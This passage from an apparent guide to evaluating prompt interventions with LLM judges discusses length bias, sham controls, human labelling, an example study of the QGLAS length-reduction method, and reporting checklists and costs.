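| First judge, length-controlled | 53% | 47% to 59% |
| Second judge | 57% | 53% to 61% |
| Third judge | 58% | 54% to 62% |
| Sham prompt, first judge | 58% | 54% to 62% |
| Held-out judge, 2,000 fresh prompts | 57% | 55% to 59% |
| People, 200 pairs | 50% | 43% to 57% |

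The raw result and the fresh prompts make luck an unlikely explanation, and the judge swap makes it unlikely that most of the gain came from one judge's particular preferences. None of these results can separate the effect of candour from that of length, because all the judges may prefer longer answers. The length-controlled result could have separated them, but its interval includes both 50% and 55%.

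People's verdicts are the most informative because they don't depend on any judge's preferences. They differ from the first judge's verdicts by 10 points, with a standard error of about 4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 7-point difference between people's verdicts and the second judge's could be due to chance.

Suppose the team had decided in advance to pay for 200 human-labelled pairs and to keep its old prompt unless the interval for human preference was entirely above 50%. The interval was not, so the team would keep the old prompt. No test measured candour, so the team has no evidence that it improved or that it stayed the same. A 55% preference among readers is still possible.

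The most likely reason for the judge's 60% is that it rewards longer answers. The regression's length coefficient of 0.60 is more than three standard errors from zero. The sham prompt, which asked for thorough answers instead of candid ones, scored nearly as well as the candour prompt, and readers did not share the judge's preference. A padding test of this explanation would require 500 more verdicts.

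The main flaw in the team's plan was that it tested a claim about candour by asking which answer was better overall. The first step would have exposed this. Adding candour to the judge's list of criteria might not have helped, because the judge might have scored it much like the others. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges score answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. In one comparison, the rank correlations between most of the criteria were above 0.93. Better models may be better in several ways at once, but one would expect scores for conciseness and completeness to differ more than that.

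The criteria also left much of the variance in the overall verdict unexplained, from 26% for GPT-4o-mini to about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. These are old judges, but the team's "candour score" may still mostly repeat the judge's general impression. A judge asked only about candour, or a test with known true and false claims, would measure candour better.

### Other patterns of results

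| Pattern | Most likely reading | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The gain passes every test, and no loss exceeds its margin | The stated property improved on prompts like these | Adopt the intervention |
| Only judges from one model family see a gain | Those judges share a taste, or the others can't detect the property | Run a positive control, then have people label the disputed pairs |
| The gain disappears at equal length, but people prefer the longer answers | The gain needs its extra length | Decide whether it is worth the reading time, and test it under a length limit |
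| The intervention beats the baseline but not the sham | Something the two share produced the gain | Use the simpler of the two |
| The gain appears on the tuning prompts but not on fresh ones | The winning version was lucky | Drop it, or tune again and test on new prompts |
| The gain on fresh prompts appears only with the tuning judge | The intervention adapted to that judge | Tune with a different measure |
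| People prefer the new answers, but safety gets worse | The preference may be real, but it doesn't make up for the harm | Reject or repair the intervention, and check whether flattery explains the preference |
| People see a gain that the judges miss | The judges can't detect the property | Rely on the human result and replace the judge |
| The judge fails its positive control, or the intervals are too wide | The instrument is too coarse to decide | Report the result as undecided, and get a better measure or more data |

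The last pattern is easy to mishandle because the evaluator can choose among several correction formulas, and one may give a more favourable result. Fiedler advises against choosing an estimator for that reason. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are poor, the evaluator should make a weaker claim.

### A published example of layered checks

In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models give shorter answers without lowering their quality. Their method, QGLAS, trains the model with reinforcement learning and gives a bonus for brevity only to answers that a quality score already favours. The same pattern of checks would work for a training-free intervention, such as a prompt or a steering vector.

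Weng and colleagues compared QGLAS on Qwen3-4B with two rival methods, GR³ and GRLC, at settings where all three produced answers about a third shorter than those from training for quality alone. GPT-4.1 judged the answers against a fixed baseline on the two parts of Arena-Hard-v2. The researchers then adjusted these verdicts for length and, separately, gave the same answers to a second judge, Qwen3.5-397B.

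| Method | Hard prompts, GPT-4.1 | Hard prompts, length-controlled | Hard prompts, second judge | Creative writing, GPT-4.1 | Creative writing, length-controlled | Creative writing, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-only training | 21.0 | 16.6 | 14.3 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 59.9 |
| QGLAS | 20.4 | 17.3 | 14.1 | 50.5 | 48.3 | 60.4 |
| GR³ | 17.1 | 14.1 | 11.1 | 45.5 | 44.5 | 56.4 |
| GRLC | 20.1 | 16.9 | 12.2 | 42.5 | 41.2 | 54.2 |

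QGLAS scored higher than both rivals in every column. The second judge's scores differed in overall level from GPT-4.1's, but both judges ranked the four methods in the same order. Weng and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 compare QGLAS directly with each rival at nearly equal length, using three training runs of each method. QGLAS scored above 50 in all twelve comparisons, with averages from 55.1 to 70.1. The training signal came from a separate reward model, so the training did not optimise directly for either judge.

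The paper does not claim that QGLAS beats quality-only training, because the length-controlled intervals overlap. The same caution should apply to its length-controlled lead over GRLC on hard prompts, which is only 0.4 points, while the interval around the QGLAS score extends more than a point each way. The direct comparison, which QGLAS won with 55.1, is better evidence. No people rated the answers, so the two judges could still share a preference that readers don't have.

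The study also shows why a team still needs ability checks. On a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, QGLAS kept 98.4% of quality-only training's average improvement across three tests. That average includes a large loss on IFBench, which uses fixed rules to check whether a model follows instructions. The IFBench score fell from 53.0 to 40.1 after quality-only training and to 39.0 with QGLAS, while the judged score on hard prompts rose from 28.3 to 59.3 with QGLAS. The length bonus caused little of the IFBench loss. Qwen3-4B's IFBench score rose with two other sources of training reward, which suggests that the quality reward caused the loss.

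### What to report

Recent papers on judges recommend different checks because they address different errors. Norman and colleagues want evaluators to validate the judge before using it. Their protocol requires chance-corrected agreement, both answer orders, at least three repeated runs, and two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers. If the judge's verdicts are very consistent across runs, the evaluator must also check that the consistency doesn't just come from position bias.

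Fiedler focuses more on the final score and wants the report to state whether it is raw or corrected, which labels the correction used, and whether the interval accounts for variation in the test items, the calibration labels and repeated judge runs. The report should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model. Yang and colleagues want a record of the process, including unreadable replies, the rule for handling them and the treatment of ties.

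*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) adds questions about the human raters, such as their expertise, language skills, pay and conflicts of interest. It reviewed 33 papers that used judges in multilingual settings or for languages with little training data. Fifteen relied on one family of judge models, and eight reported no check of the judge. Even a reported check may not cover every language the judge is used for. One team built a dialogue judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English.

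Researchers disagree about how much attention length bias still needs. Norman and colleagues say that evaluators using standard pairwise rubrics no longer need to give it a prominent place, because the correlation between length and verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They add that other rubrics and tasks could give different results. Yang and colleagues still ask for a padding test. On that test, they measured a bias of about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges and 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B.

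The padding test is the safer choice. Soumik's version found a strong preference for padding in Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the judges that Norman and colleagues found almost unbiased. Their measure may be insensitive, since fuller answers are often better and a correlation so close to zero would be surprising even for a fair judge.

Judges' rankings also change from one benchmark to another, so an evaluator who can check the judge against human ratings only once should do so on the answers the intervention produced.

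A minimal report on a training-free intervention would contain:

- the claim, the smallest worthwhile gain and the acceptable losses, as written before testing
- the full intervention, the model version, the decoding settings and the number of versions tried
- the judge's version and rubric, the handling of answer order and ties, and the number of unreadable replies
- wins, losses and ties, with the win rate, its interval and the kinds of variation the interval covers
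- the average length of both sets of answers and the length-controlled win rate
- results for the sham, the simplest alternative and a second judge on the same answers
- the human win rate, who the raters were, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the pairs they labelled
- the change in each safety and ability measure, with its interval and margin
- the saved answers and raw verdicts, so that others can repeat the analysis

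If the team skipped a test, the report should say so.

### When the protocol costs more than the intervention

After the original 500 verdicts, the invented team needs about 5,000 more for the reversed order, two new judges, two sham comparisons, the fresh prompts and a padding test. At the April 2026 prices, these cost between $1 and $30. Most of the cost of testing is staff time and human labels, and a developer might reasonably object to spending weeks testing a prompt that took ten minutes to write. Whether the testing is worthwhile also depends on how much harm a mistake could do, since the prompt can affect every answer an assistant gives.

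For an internal tool whose prompt is easy to change back, a shorter version is enough. The team writes down its claim and checks the length of the existing answers. It then combines three steps in one run by having a judge from a new model family compare the candour prompt directly with the sham on 500 fresh prompts, in both orders. This takes 1,000 answers and 1,000 verdicts, which cost at most about $6. A clear win for the candour prompt would make luck, adaptation to the first judge and the effect of a generic request unlikely explanations. A failure wouldn't show which of them had produced the original gain, but the team would drop the prompt anyway.

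Two colleagues should also read 50 of the pairs without knowing which answer is which. This takes about five hours in total. With 50 pairs, they can reliably detect only a preference of about 70% or more, but they may notice faults that don't show up in a win rate, such as expressing doubt about plain facts. Finally, the team runs whatever safety and ability tests it already has.

Passing this version justifies using the prompt in that tool, but not releasing it to the public or publishing a claim that it makes models more candid. It also isn't enough to support a claim about safety, because a test of 50 pairs has about a 60% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1% of answers.
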